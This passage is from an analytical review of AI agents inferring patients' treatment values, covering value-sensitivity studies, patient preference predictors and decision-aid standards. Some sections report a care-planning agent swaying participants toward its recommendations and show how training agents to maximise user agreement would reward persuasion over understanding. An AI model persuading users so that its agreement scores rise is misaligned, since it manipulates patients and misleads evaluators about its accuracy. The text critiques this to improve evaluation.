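Every model marked the patient's values as acknowledged in every trial where the patient stated any. This is weak evidence, because the models were filling in a true-or-false field after being instructed to take preferences into account. Their ratings moved by an average of only 0.5 to 1.1 points, or 13% to 27% of the possible range. The paper's text gives 3% to 7%, which is inconsistent with its own index, possibly because someone divided by four twice.

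Even the correct percentages somewhat understate how responsive the models were. The averages include the four remarks that had no expected effect on aggressiveness, and a model that starts at 2 can become only one point more conservative. Claude and Gemini missed the expected direction five times between them, and each time the rating did not change. In four of those five cases, the patient wanted cheaper, more natural or less burdensome care, so a recommendation that was already cautious may have suited them. This explanation fits GPT-5.2 less well, because at least one of its two misses was a move in the wrong direction.

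The difference in the models' defaults could matter more to users than the size of the shifts, because many people will ask for advice without mentioning their values. GPT-5.2 rated its default recommendation 4 for the heart patient and 3 for the cancer patient, while Claude rated its own 2 for both. If the ratings are comparable, the choice of model could determine how aggressive a patient's recommendation is.

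The ratings may not be comparable across models. No clinician checked them, and a 4 from one model might describe much the same treatment as a 2 from another. A model could also change its rating or the treatment without changing the other. The study is best read as a pilot because it had only two cases and ran each combination once.

Changing the prompt had little effect. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* tested six changes on GPT-5.2 with the heart case, where the rating had moved as expected for only four of the eight remarks under the original prompt. That count rose to five when the model had to score each option against the patient's values, and also when it had to state its own default leanings first. Giving it worked examples, or asking what it would recommend to someone with the opposite values, raised the index from 0.17 to 0.23 but did not make the rating move as expected for more remarks.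 Having it list the patient's values before answering lowered the index to 0.15. None of these differences was statistically significant. The sixth change, sending the recommendation to a second AI reviewer, made no difference because the reviewer's comments were never used to revise the recommendation.

### Recommendations built from documented values

An earlier study had people judge the recommendations instead. In *Incorporating patient values in large language model recommendations*, Nolan, Balch and colleagues (2024) invented 50 critical care patients who needed urgent treatment decisions but could not make them. They wrote five value profiles for each patient, using numerical rankings, written questionnaire answers and free text. A language model read each case and profile, then recommended whether to go ahead with the treatment under consideration.

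Three experts gave the recommendations an average of 3.92 out of 5 for being medically reasonable and 3.58 for reflecting the patient's documented values. The second score is hard to interpret unless we know how the experts would have rated recommendations made without the profile, because advice that suits most patients will seem to reflect the values of many of them.

Short free-text narratives produced the highest scores. This is encouraging for an agent that can read a user's messages, but the researchers wrote the narratives to describe the patient's values, and ordinary messages seldom describe values so clearly.

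*An LLM-based decision aid for collaborative decision-making in juvenile idiopathic arthritis* describes a tool for a form of childhood arthritis. The tool also acknowledged preferences well, but its treatment recommendations agreed poorly with those of rheumatologists and with the care patients had received. It followed guidelines strictly, so the disagreement may reflect its clinical judgment more than its respect for what families wanted.

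### Judging models by their decisions

A model's decisions are better evidence of its priorities than its own account of them. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* They asked models to diagnose a patient or defer the decision, and separately asked how likely the illness was. They used the answers to infer how heavily each model must weigh a missed illness, a false alarm and a deferral for its decisions to make sense.

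The priorities the researchers inferred this way matched 61% to 82% of each model's decisions, while the priorities the models reported when asked matched only 24% to 58%. The comparison favors the inferred priorities, because the researchers fitted them to the same decisions, but the gap is still a good reason to distrust the self-ratings in *The Value Sensitivity Gap*. When the researchers told the models which priorities to use, they usually moved in the right direction, though often too little or too far. GPT-5 with high reasoning moved the wrong way in about one in eight settings.

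Newer models seem to follow such instructions better. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) gave 18 model configurations 1,248 descriptions of patients who might need emergency care. They told the models how much worse it was to miss an emergency than to send someone to hospital unnecessarily. As in the earlier CPR example, this ratio sets the probability of an emergency above which the model should recommend emergency care.

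GPT-5.4 followed these instructions closely. GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models also did so with reasoning switched on, but they barely responded with little or no reasoning. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 consistently moved in the right direction, but by less than the instructions called for. Without instructions, the models' priorities varied widely and changed with the amount of reasoning.

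These results are more encouraging than those of *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, but the task was easier in one respect. The researchers supplied an exact ratio, whereas a patient is more likely to say that quality of life matters more than length of life, leaving the model to decide how much more. The ratios also described the relative seriousness of triage errors, not any patient's treatment values. An agent might do better if it first turned a user's answers into explicit trade-offs, such as giving up ten months of life to avoid severe fatigue, and then reasoned from those.

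A model may also give patients' wishes too little weight when they conflict with other considerations. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), Chandak, Alkin and colleagues gave 12 models and 25 American physicians 50 dilemmas, each of which stated what the patient or surrogate wanted. In one, the parents of a very premature baby with severe brain bleeding want intensive care to continue, but several clinicians consider it disproportionate. The researchers used the choices to estimate the relative weight each model and physician gave to respecting the patient's wishes, doing good, avoiding harm and being fair.

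The physicians as a group gave 43.7% of the weight to respecting patients' wishes. GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Sonar Pro gave it between 6.1% and 12.8%, and their overall priorities were further from the group's than those of about 95% of individual physicians. The other eight models' priorities were within the physicians' range. The exact weights are uncertain, because when physicians relabeled which values each option served, the top value changed for six of the 12 models. The weights also change between versions, and GPT-5.6 Sol, tested in July, gave patients' wishes about twice the weight that GPT-5.2 had.

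As in *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, the models mentioned values more readily than they acted on them. Their explanations usually covered the values on both sides, yet most models gave the same recommendation nearly every time, even on cases that split the physicians. In another test, of three models, the researchers reversed a value-laden statement, for instance by making a patient prefer the other treatment. This changed 23% of decisions, compared with 3% when they reran the original case. Some of the unchanged decisions were reasonable, because one reversed statement shouldn't settle every dilemma. But users can't assume an agent will change its advice whenever their wishes change.

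### People who came round to the agent's view

An agent can also make its recommendation match the patient's wishes by changing those wishes. *Empowering Patient Autonomy* (Allen, Levy and Wilkinson, 2026) lists threats to authentic decision-making among the risks of using language models to help patients give informed consent. It also warns that patients may click through such a process as they do a website's terms and conditions.

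Sim, Foong and colleagues observed something like this influence in Singapore in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2026). They built ACPAgent, a prototype based on GPT-4o, to explore whether an AI could speak for people who can no longer decide about their care. Fifteen participants aged 41 to 68 selected the activities and goals that mattered to them, and rated how much pain and expense they would accept for a longer life. They then considered five scenarios, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of a terminal illness, and said whether they would want CPR in each. They saw the agent's recommendation and reasons only afterward, and then said whether they agreed.

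Participants agreed with 65 of the 75 recommendations (86.7%). NUS Medicine reports the same figure for its early prototype, probably from the same study. The published decisions show that the agent matched only 56 of participants' 75 first choices (74.7%). In another nine cases (12%), participants had first chosen the opposite but then said the recommendation fitted their own view. They did not answer the CPR question again, so it is unclear how many would have changed their decision.

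Predicting the most common first choice in each scenario would have been right 53 times (70.7%), only three fewer than the agent. From the second scenario on, participants had already read the agent's earlier advice when they made their first choice, so those choices were not entirely independent of it. In the first scenario, the agent matched 12 of 15 people, the same number it would have matched by recommending CPR to everyone.

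The decisions also suggest that the agent was mostly repeating what participants had just told it. Its prompt included the participant's answers from the previous scenario, and in 57 of the 60 later decisions it recommended what the participant had chosen there, even though the patient's condition had changed. The agent anticipated only two of the 17 times that participants switched their choice between scenarios.

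This makes the nine changes of view more worrying. In at least five, the agent had repeated the person's previous choice, which the person had reversed for the new scenario. The agent's reasons may have convinced participants because they echoed the participants' own words. One participant complained that the agent was "just very agreeable", and another felt that it was training her to plan her care more than she was training it.

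Kenny Choo, one of the researchers, warns against treating the 86.7% as a measure of success. In Asia Research News' *Speaking for patients who cannot speak for themselves*, he says that high agreement may mean the system captured someone's values, but may also reflect acquiescence, too much trust in automation, or "simply an agreeable model". He is also concerned about authorship, because people who adopt an agent's words may adopt a position along with them, even when they welcome the help, as did one participant who was pleased that the agent had given her words for her feelings.

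### Advice to patients with advanced cancer

ACPAgent's participants were mostly imagining illnesses they did not have. *Impact of Large Language Model-Generated versus Clinician-Generated Advice on Resuscitation Preferences* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 189 patients with advanced cancer in an emergency department to read structured advice from a senior clinician, ChatGPT-5.0 Mini or DeepSeek. It measured how much each patient's score on a scale of care preferences changed.

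The changes were similar in all three groups. The average change was 0.10 points lower with DeepSeek's advice than with the clinician's (95% confidence interval for the difference −0.75 to 0.56), and 0.35 points higher with ChatGPT's (−0.24 to 0.94). The researchers had decided in advance that AI advice would count as "non-inferior" if the whole interval was above −1.7, and both intervals were well above it.

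However, every patient got advice, so the trial cannot show that any of it changed preferences. The results would look much the same if all three kinds of advice had a strong effect or none had any. The randomized trials of videos about CPR avoided this problem by including patients who did not see a video.

The trial's main measure also tests whether the AI changes patients' preferences as much as clinicians do, without checking whether the new preferences suit the patients' values better. If a clinician pushed patients toward a choice they would later regret, an AI that pushed them equally hard would pass. Patient satisfaction did not differ significantly (p = 0.578), although the paper's conclusion states that it was higher with the AI. The AI's advice scored higher for readability, which should help patients understand their options but might also make poor advice more persuasive.

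### How influence raises an accuracy score

Suppose that an agent correctly predicts a share *a* of patients' first choices. After reading its advice, a share *s* of the patients it misread come round to its view, and nobody moves the other way. An evaluator who compares the agent's predictions with patients' final answers will get:

score = a + (1 − a) × s

For ACPAgent, *a* is 56/75 and *s* is 9/19, because nine of the 19 mismatches ended in agreement. The formula gives 74.7% + (25.3% × 47.4%) = 86.7%. The 12-point increase comes entirely from people who changed their minds to agree with the agent.

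An agent that knew nothing about patients' values could benefit even more. If it tossed a coin between two options, it would match half of first choices. With the same influence over the patients it misread, its final score would be 50% + (50% × 47.4%) = 73.7%, about what ACPAgent achieved on first choices. Kappa corrects for chance, but it would not expose the problem. If equal numbers of patients had wanted each option at first, kappa would rise from 0 to 0.47, well above the roughly 0.3 for the American clinicians who guessed whether their patients wanted longer life or comfort.

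Influence can also make the worse of two agents look better:

| | First choices it predicts | Misread patients who come round | Final score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Careful agent | 80% | 10% | 82% |
| Persuasive agent | 65% | 60% | 86% |

The persuasive agent misreads 35 patients in 100 and the careful agent misreads 20, but the persuasive agent scores higher. Training agents to maximize users' agreement would therefore reward persuasion as well as understanding, and persuasion may be easier to learn.

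The error can grow if the agent saves each final answer as evidence of the user's values, because its next prediction will rely partly on its own earlier advice. If the user keeps agreeing, their answers will also look more consistent, and an evaluator could mistake that consistency for a settled preference.

An agent that acts for a person could mistake its own actions for evidence of the person's values, even without persuading them of anything. For example, it might book someone with back pain to see a surgeon because the surgeon has the earliest opening, then find the appointment in their calendar months later and count it as a sign that they favor surgery. None of these studies tested this, because none used everyday behavior. A developer could reduce the risk by labeling every action that the agent started.

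Some influence is desirable, such as correcting a false belief about CPR. Comparing people's first and final answers cannot separate this kind of influence from persuasion. Researchers could separate them by randomly assigning people in imagined scenarios to three groups. One would get only the facts, another would also get the agent's real recommendation, and the third would instead get the opposite recommendation with equally fluent reasons. The first group would show how many people change their minds because of the facts alone. If people in the other two groups moved toward whichever recommendation they got, the agent's agreement score would be measuring its influence.

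## Predicting for patients who can no longer answer

Tests that compare people's answers before and after an agent's advice work only on people who can answer. Suppose the woman who took a blood thinner has the stroke she feared and can't tell her doctors whether she wants a feeding tube. They ask her son what she would want, and he considers consulting her agent.

### What the son has to work out

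In many countries, a surrogate must follow the standard of substituted judgment, which means deciding as the patient would have decided, rather than by what the surrogate would want for themselves or thinks is best for the patient. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp, 2026) divides this standard into a counterfactual question and a moral claim. The question is what the patient would choose in the present circumstances if she could still decide. The claim is that the surrogate ought to make that choice, usually out of respect for the autonomy she once had.

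Substituted judgment is needed only when the patient left no usable instructions. Funer and Hempeler (2026), in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, describe the usual order. Surrogates should first follow what the patient said or wrote about such a situation. If there are no such instructions, they should use her values and earlier choices to work out what she would presumably want. If those are unknown, they should choose whatever would benefit her most.

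Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* why nobody can check the son's answer afterward. His mother may never have mentioned feeding tubes, and she can't confirm his guess now. If the doctors withhold the tube and she dies, she will never be able to. Even if she recovers, the stroke may have changed her, so her answer then may differ from the one she would have given before it.

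It is also unclear what a predictor should aim to predict. Earp and colleagues want it to identify the treatment that fits a patient's deeper values, which may differ from what she would have chosen. They give the example of a patient who would have refused intravenous drugs only because of a morbid fear of needles. But someone then has to decide whether a refusal expresses values or fear, and that can be hard, as with the man who dreads a bleed more than a stroke.

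### Predicting from what similar people want

Shalowitz and colleagues imagined a 70-year-old Native American man with a PhD, severe Alzheimer's disease and pneumonia. A clinician would enter these facts into a computer, which would use the preferences of similar people to estimate how likely he was to want antibiotics. If 90% of those people would refuse them, the clinician would have strong evidence that he would too.

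In *Treatment Decision Making for Incapacitated Patients*, Rid and Wendler (2014) examined whether such a "Patient Preference Predictor" was feasible. It would use large surveys that linked people's characteristics to the treatments they said they would want. According to Funer and Hempeler, Rid and Wendler considered using it to inform a discussion, to set a default that applied unless the surrogate objected, or to set a stronger default that gave way only to compelling evidence that it conflicted with the patient's values. A wrong prediction could do more harm under a stronger default.

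Critics object that such a predictor uses facts about other people. Sharadin, in *Personalized Patient Preference Predictors are Neither Technically Feasible nor Ethically Desirable*, compares it to sentencing an offender partly on the reoffending rate of the offender's race. A judge should consider only what bears on this person's disposition to reoffend, and in Sharadin's view a decision about resuscitation should likewise rest on what disposes this patient to want it or not. Better accuracy would not answer this objection, which is about the kind of evidence used.

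### A model built on one person's records

In reply, Earp and colleagues proposed a personalized predictor in 2024. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* describes a language model fine-tuned on text by or about one patient, such as emails, blog posts, health records and questionnaire answers. The training data could also include purchase and browsing histories. Developers could give health records more influence by repeating them more often during training.

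The paper applies this to the young woman in a coma, whose husband and parents disagree about what she would have wanted. The model might indicate that she would want tube feeding to continue, even if most women like her would not. It would also estimate how certain she would be and how much she would want her family involved in the decision. When Earp and colleagues defended the proposal in early 2026, they had not yet completed and formally tested a detailed prototype, so the two sides were mostly debating a design.

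Fine-tuning a model on a patient's personal data only partly resolves the objection that its predictions rely on other people, because the model keeps what it learned from their writing. Critics quoted by Earp and colleagues worry that it could fall back on the most common view. Earp and colleagues respond that this depends on how developers train the model, and that only testing can show whether it happens.

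Another criticism is that a machine can't appreciate a patient's reasons. One reply, in the 2024 paper, is that nobody would object if a relative correctly reported what the patient had said without knowing her reasons. This is persuasive when the model relays something she said, but less so when it infers her wishes from her purchases.

### Doubts about accuracy and wording

Sharadin sees little reason to expect language models to predict patients' preferences well. They learn to predict the next piece of text, and a model that predicts one thing well may be useless for another. We wouldn't expect a climate model, for example, to predict medical preferences, however much data it had. Sharadin adds that a language model's answers can change with the politeness, punctuation or word choice of the question. Biller-Andorno and colleagues, whom Earp and colleagues also answer, say that language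 models are not accurate enough for clinical use and that researchers have not agreed on how to evaluate them.

Earp and colleagues accept that prompt wording is a problem. They suggest testing prompts systematically and letting staff choose only from those that work well, and they note that wording sways people too. Developers could measure the problem fairly easily by asking the same question in 20 ways. If the answer changed, the predictor should mark it as uncertain, though a stable answer could still be wrong.

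On accuracy, Earp and colleagues cite the Swiss model that predicted preferences about CPR and the interview-based imitations by Park and colleagues. They write that "something like 85% accuracy" would be much better than most surrogates achieve. However, the 85% is relative to how consistently people repeated their own answers, which was about 80% of the time. The imitations were therefore right about 0.85 × 0.80 = 68% of the time, the same as the average for surrogates. The two 68% figures come from very different questions, so they don't show that the methods are equally good, but they give no reason to expect a large advantage for the AI.

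The two sides have moved somewhat closer on how accurate a predictor must be. The 2024 paper said a predictor need only be somewhat better than surrogates, whose accuracy it put near chance. Biller-Andorno and colleagues replied that a predictor used to question relatives or settle their disputes should clearly outperform them. Earp and colleagues now concede that their strongest case depends on a significant gain in accuracy. They still think a predictor only as accurate as relatives could help patients who have none, which seems right if the alternative is knowing nothing about their wishes.

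### Whether personal evidence makes a predictor unnecessary

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that personalized predictors face a dilemma. If a patient's records reveal what she wanted, her family and doctors should read them directly. If the records don't reveal it, the predictor will still produce an answer, based on patterns in other people's writing.

Marchegiani's example is Alice, who has brain damage after a car crash and would be completely paralyzed if she survived on life support. Suppose that a month earlier she wrote to a close friend that she could imagine nothing worse than such paralysis. A predictor might correctly conclude that she would refuse life support, but her family would learn more from the message itself, including its date and recipient. If Alice had never written about anything relevant, the predictor might still give its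 answer with the same confidence.

The evidence could also conflict. Alice might have spent years telling her family that withdrawing life support was a sin, then confided to a friend that she was having doubts. Marchegiani expects a fine-tuned model to favor the older view because it appears more often. Giving personal messages extra weight would not help, since both views appear in them.

Marchegiani proposes a "Patient Preference Retriever" instead. It would turn the clinical question into one statement for treatment and one against, search the patient's records for passages close in meaning to each, and quote those passages with their dates and sources. The family and doctors would then interpret them.

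But a retriever would also have to make inferences. Marchegiani's sample output treats Alice's registration as an organ donor as evidence that she may not have wanted life-sustaining treatment, and her description of her faith as a big part of who she is as evidence that she may have. Both are weak evidence about life support, and the headings could easily mislead a worried family.

The dilemma also seems to leave out evidence that is useful only in combination. Suppose a patient had made 30 practice choices between treatments, none of which matched the decision her doctors now face. No single choice would settle that decision, but a statistical model fitted to all 30 might predict fairly well what she would choose. Marchegiani replies that someone with time for such exercises should complete an advance directive instead. That is good advice, but no directive covers every situation.

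Before Marchegiani's paper appeared, Earp and colleagues suggested that a predictor could give reasons a family can assess, such as an old email in which the patient said he would never want to live like a friend's father after a stroke. But as Marchegiani points out, there is currently no reliable way to link a fine-tuned model's answer to a particular item in its training data, so a predictor would need a retriever to show that the email existed.

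Marchegiani grants that a predictor's accuracy without direct evidence is an empirical question, but thinks it would have to be significantly more accurate than a retriever to justify being less transparent. Researchers could test the dilemma by separating patients whose records contain an explicit statement about the decision from those whose records do not. If Marchegiani is right, a personalized predictor should do no better than a population rule for patients without such a statement. These patients are especially relevant to agents that learn from everyday behavior, since bookings and purchases rarely include an explicit wish about treatment.

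### Private messages and public selves

Reading a patient's messages could expose secrets she never meant her family to learn. Earp and colleagues would ideally get her permission in advance, and they note that hospitals can run a model on their own computers without sending data elsewhere. If she gave no permission, a surrogate might consent for her, or the model might use only public information.

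These measures protect the patient's data from outsiders better than from her relatives. People who never wrote an advance directive may not have authorized a predictor either. A patient's messages also contain other people's secrets, which her consent doesn't cover. Marchegiani admits that a retriever would worsen the privacy problem by showing private messages word for word, and suggests that someone bound by confidentiality could review them first.

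Online data may also misrepresent the patient. In *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* (2024), Blumenthal-Barby, Fletcher and colleagues imagine a woman in intensive care who tended to project a happy image to her friends. Her children saw her quality of life decline, but her Facebook posts, which are three years old, don't show it. Earp and colleagues reply that developers could use interviews and health records instead of social media, and that people also try to make a good impression when they plan their care with a doctor. Their reply defends the use of personal data in general but gives little reason to trust Facebook posts.

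Blumenthal-Barby and colleagues raise the harder problem that sincere statements can be mistaken. Someone might often say that they would rather die than live with a spinal cord injury, yet many people with such injuries find life better than they had expected. A predictor that learned from those statements would repeat the mistake. Earp and colleagues correctly respond that any alternative, including an advance directive, has the same weakness, but this doesn't make the patient any better protected.

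### Pressure on relatives to obey

In the same example, the woman's children doubt that dialysis would help her, but the algorithm predicts that she would want it. Blumenthal-Barby and colleagues fear that doctors would feel bound by the prediction because courts give substituted judgment priority over a patient's best interests. An exhausted family might also find it hard to resist a tool that seems to offer a direct answer.

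Earp and colleagues would let families decline to use the predictor unless the patient was known to have wanted it, in which case the presumption would be to use it. Relatives and clinicians would remain responsible for the decision. Disagreeing with the prediction might help relatives notice that they were following their own wishes instead of the patient's. An anonymous reviewer of the paper objected that families might feel obliged to use the tool even if it were optional, and Earp and colleagues agree that they might. They have not yet resolved this objection, but they propose starting with small studies that measure the pressure on families.

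Relatives have mixed views about predicting patients' preferences. In interviews for *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported the idea, but a major theme was that surrogates should determine how treatment decisions are made. Some worried that hospitals would use predictions to deny expensive care. Patients may care less about their relatives having authority. The 2024 proposal cites research in which only 21.8% of participants still gave priority to family involvement after learning that surrogates often don't know patients' preferences.

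### Testing predictions without a final answer

Nobody can check a prediction for a patient who never regains capacity, but researchers can test the method on people who can still answer. Earp and colleagues propose asking competent people about hypothetical scenarios, as researchers already do when testing relatives, and comparing their answers with predictions from relatives, a personalized predictor and other methods. The answers would still be about imagined illnesses.

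To get closer to the real situation, they suggest studying people who are about to lose capacity, or who turn out to have been close to losing it. Researchers would compare predictions from earlier data with what these patients said shortly before losing capacity and, if they recovered, afterward. Patients awaiting major surgery might be suitable, since some will spend days on a ventilator and later be able to talk about it.

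The answer a patient gave before losing capacity is probably a better reference than one given after recovery. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that being glad of a decision later is different from having been willing to make it, and that a treatment can change what a person wants. Answers after recovery also come only from survivors. Suppose doctors followed a predictor for 100 patients, treating the 70 it predicted would want treatment and letting the other 30 die. If half of those treated recovered, 35 patients could say whether it was right about them. None of the 30 could, so the survivors' answers would miss the predictor's most serious mistakes.

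During a test, researchers should therefore hide the predictions from the treating doctors, record every patient's own answer while the patient can still give it, and remove that answer from the data given to the predictor. Even then, the results would be less certain for patients who lose capacity without warning, like the young woman in the coma.

### When the patient can still answer

The case for guessing what a patient wants is much weaker when the patient can answer, because Earp and colleagues defend their predictor mainly as an alternative to unreliable relatives and missing directives, and as an option for patients who have nobody to speak for them.

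A patient's decision also has an authority that a prediction lacks. Funer and Hempeler cite the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who argue that writing an advance directive is itself a choice that authorizes others to act on it, as well as evidence of what the person would choose. Wilkinson and colleagues apply the same reasoning to adults who can decide now. On the standard view, doctors should respect a capable adult's refusal of treatment even if they know for certain that the patient will regret it.

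An agent could still help the user prepare for a time when they can't answer, for example by asking for their views and then drafting an advance directive for them to correct. But a directive would not guarantee that they receive the care they want. Earp and colleagues cite a review that found no evidence that planning ahead made patients more likely to receive care that matched their goals.

Capacity can also return, so if a patient is delirious with an infection and the decision can safely wait until the delirium clears, her doctors should wait and ask her. Even patients who can't make the decision may show what they want now, for instance by repeatedly pulling out a feeding tube. Earp and colleagues say that surrogates should take such attitudes into account, both as clues to earlier preferences and because they matter in themselves. An agent with access only to the patient's old messages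 would miss these attitudes.

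## Safeguards from decision-aid research

When a user can still answer questions, an agent has to explain the options and ask about the user's values without steering them. Decision-aid researchers have worked on this problem for decades and have agreed on standards. Those standards cover only tools that inform patients, so an agent that also books or buys things for them needs some additional safeguards.

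### The international checklist

The International Patient Decision Aid Standards (IPDAS) are a checklist for developing and judging decision aids. Volk, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Updated International Patient Decision Aid Standards (IPDAS version 5.0)*, published the current version in June, the first update since 2013. Stacey, Volk and colleagues (2025), in *International Patient Decision Aid Standards Update (IPDAS 5.0)*, list the criteria. To count as a decision aid at all, a tool must:

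- describe the health condition
- state the decision
- identify the audience
- list the options, including waiting or doing nothing where relevant
- describe the benefits of the options
- describe their harms
- ask patients which of these matter most to them, or describe what it is like to live with the consequences

Ten essential criteria aim to prevent harmful bias. Three of them apply only to screening. For a treatment decision, the aid must:

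- use the best available evidence
- describe how potential users helped to design or refine it
- present good and bad features in a balanced way
- state clearly who paid for it
- cite its evidence in full
- give its date of production or publication
- explain how its developers will update it

Another 54 criteria are desirable but optional, including some that a patient might expect to be compulsory. Every criterion about probabilities is optional, so an aid can meet the minimum without giving the likelihood of a stroke or a bleed. Evidence that the aid works is also optional. A drug company can fund an aid about its own drug if the aid discloses the funding, because only the optional criteria rule out money from a source that stands to gain.

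These levels reflect votes as well as evidence. The organizers drew their proposals from reviews of the research, then put them to 202 voters from 26 countries. A change needed 66% agreement in each of four groups: patients, health professionals, researchers and policy makers. Exercises that ask patients to work out their values are rated optional, although randomized trials show that they slightly reduce choices that conflict with those values. Disclosing funding sources is rated essential, mainly because voters agreed that it guards against bias.

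Many existing aids fall short of the minimum. *Appraising the Quality of Patient Decision Aids for Brain and Heart Health* checked 51 aids and found that 24 (47%) met all seven essential criteria for treatment decisions. Nearly all (96%) presented the options in a balanced way, but only 76% disclosed their funding and 67% had an update policy. Evaluators should check which version of the standards a developer is referring to. *Decision aids for thrombolytic therapy in acute ischemic stroke*, a review of nine aids, used version 4.0, which has 44 criteria and different minimum requirements.

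### NICE's rules for presenting risks

NICE, the body that issues guidance for the health service in England, is stricter about numbers. Under NICE's *Standards framework for shared-decision-making support tools, including patient decision aids* (2021), developers must:

- give absolute risks, such as an increase from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, rather than say that a risk doubles
- use the same denominator throughout, so that patients compare 7 in 100 with 20 in 100 and not 1 in 14 with 1 in 5
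- state the period, such as one year of treatment
- where possible, describe both the people who have an outcome and the people who don't

An aid must also help people decide what matters most to them and tell others what that is. Its developers must declare their funding and conflicts of interest. The usual target for the text is a reading age of 9 to 11. Developers must involve patients in creating the aid, but NICE treats field testing as an enhancement, much as IPDAS does.

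NICE says that decision aids do not advise people to choose one option over another and should not replace a conversation with a health professional. Many users will want an agent to do both. NICE last reviewed the framework in June 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and the criteria that Stacey and colleagues list do not mention AI either. More recent guidance on AI is tentative. *Prioritizing Equity in Design and Implementation of Consumer-Facing Digital Resources* (Smith and colleagues, 2026) concludes that there is little evidence on how to design AI-enabled decision aids that serve everyone fairly.

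### Checks after a decision

Once a patient has chosen, an agent can use a short knowledge test to check whether the choice was informed. For example, it might ask how many people in 100 have a serious bleed on warfarin in a year. If the patient answers incorrectly, the preference may depend on a false belief. A correct answer shows that the patient knows the risk, but the agent still can't tell from it how much the patient cares about that risk.

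Researchers can also screen for decisional conflict with the SURE test, which has four yes-or-no questions about whether patients feel sure about the best choice, know the benefits and risks, are clear about which matter most to them, and have enough support. A "no" suggests the patient needs more help, but four "yes" answers don't show that the choice suits the patient.

The agent can check values congruence, which is how well a patient's choice matches the patient's values. It must compare the choice with values that the patient stated in a separate exercise. If it uses its own inference of those values instead, it may only measure whether the patient took its advice.

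Another option is to score agents' conversations with patients. Trained observers already use scales such as OPTION to rate how well clinicians involve patients in decisions, and these scales could be adapted for agents. ISDM Society's *Special Interest Groups* describes a group that wants AI to help with the rating. An agent with a high rating would have asked good questions but might still have misunderstood the answers.

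Mulley and colleagues propose measuring the rate of preference misdiagnosis. Just after a treatment decision, but before treatment begins, a health service would invite a random sample of patients to take a crash course in the evidence on their options. Staff would check what the patients had understood, then ask, "Have you changed your mind?" Each "yes" would count as a misdiagnosis, caught in time to correct it. The service would publish the rate and tell doctors about their own errors, feedback they now lack.

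This is a good test for agents too, but a "yes" has several possible causes. Some patients would give a different answer if asked again, and others might be swayed by how the course presents the options. Patients may also stick with a decision because reversing it is awkward, as some may have done in Halpern and colleagues' trial of default options.

A control group would help with the first problem. Half of the sample could answer the question again before taking the course, and the other half afterward. If 6% of the first half and 18% of the second half changed their minds, the course probably accounted for about 12 percentage points of the change. The sample also needs to be fairly large, because if 20 of 100 patients changed their minds, the true rate could be anywhere from about 13% to 29%.

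Someone other than the agent's developer should write the course, because whoever writes it can influence the score. Mulley discloses royalties from a company that distributes decision aids, and the proposal would increase the use of such aids.

### A procedure for an agent

An agent could combine these safeguards in six steps. The table separates what the standards already include from what would be new for agents.

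| Step | Basis in the standards | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Inform the patient first | IPDAS and NICE both require information on options, benefits and harms | Many randomized trials of whole decision aids |
| 2. State the inferred value and its basis | None, an extension to agents | Apparently no trials |
| 3. Ask the patient to confirm or correct it | NICE requires help with priorities, and IPDAS accepts it as one of two alternatives. Confirming a guess is an extension | Trials of values exercises, but apparently none of confirming an inference |
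| 4. Show how each option fits | Not a minimum requirement | Trials with mixed results |
| 5. Act only within what the patient confirmed | NICE describes a formal agreement and a record. Limits on software are an extension | Apparently no trials |
| 6. Ask again when health or circumstances change | NICE repeats its steps "as necessary". Specific triggers are an extension | Studies of changing preferences, but apparently no trials of when to ask again |

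Mulley and colleagues describe a decision that shows why the steps matter. Surgery for stable heart disease can improve a patient's chance of surviving in the long term but lower it in the short term, because the operation can cause complications. A man whose greatest remaining hope is to attend his daughter's wedding in six months might therefore decline the surgery.

Suppose this man has an agent that has seen him pay for the wedding venue and book a hotel. The agent begins by explaining surgery, drug treatment and leaving things as they are, with the chances of survival at six months and five years. Fagerlin and colleagues found that 85% of values exercises came after the information. This order makes sense because patients can't weigh a risk they haven't heard of. However, trials of whole decision aids don't show how much the order contributes.

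The agent then tells him what it has inferred and why: "You've paid for a wedding in June, so I assumed that being well for it matters more to you than living longer afterward." He can now see that the agent relied on a purchase, which may mean less than the agent assumed. Perhaps he paid because his daughter couldn't afford the wedding, and he most wants to see his grandchildren grow up.

Telling him the guess could also lead him to agree with it. In the earlier blood thinner example, a leading question made a "yes" much less informative. For a decision as serious as heart surgery, the agent could record its guess, ask him an open question about what matters most, and then show him the guess. Any disagreement would be useful to discuss.

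The agent needs to ask the patient which outcome he cares about, and also how willing he is to take risks and to accept short-term pain for a long-term gain. Mulley and colleagues point out that two patients who agree on the value of every outcome may still choose differently because they differ in either respect. The question about short-term pain matters here since the choice depends on how he compares the next six months with the years that follow.

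If he confirms that the wedding comes first, the agent can show him that drug treatment fits this goal better and that surgery would fit better if he cared more about the long term. It should show how well every option fits, including those that fit poorly, and let him change how much each goal counts. This is still close to advice, which NICE says decision aids do not give. An agent that also recommends an option should therefore keep its recommendation separate from the comparison.

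The agent then acts only on what he has approved. It might book an appointment with his cardiologist to discuss delaying surgery. It should not cancel the surgeon's appointment, or decline surgery on his behalf next year, unless he has agreed to that too. By choosing "always allow", he gives the agent access to his records but doesn't confirm anything about his values.

The agent should record the value in the man's own words, along with the decision it concerned, the date and the actions he approved. PRSB's *Shared Decision Making Standard* provides a British model for such a record, which professionals share with the patient and with others who provide care. If the man later lost the ability to decide, his family could read what he had confirmed, alongside anything the agent had inferred.

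The agent should ask the patient again after the wedding, because his reason for avoiding surgery has gone. If it kept applying his old answer, he could lose years of life. A new diagnosis, a hospital stay, a bereavement or a new treatment might also be reasons to ask again. Since priorities can also shift within hours of using a decision aid, an agent should check again just before it does anything irreversible.

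### When a question is worth asking

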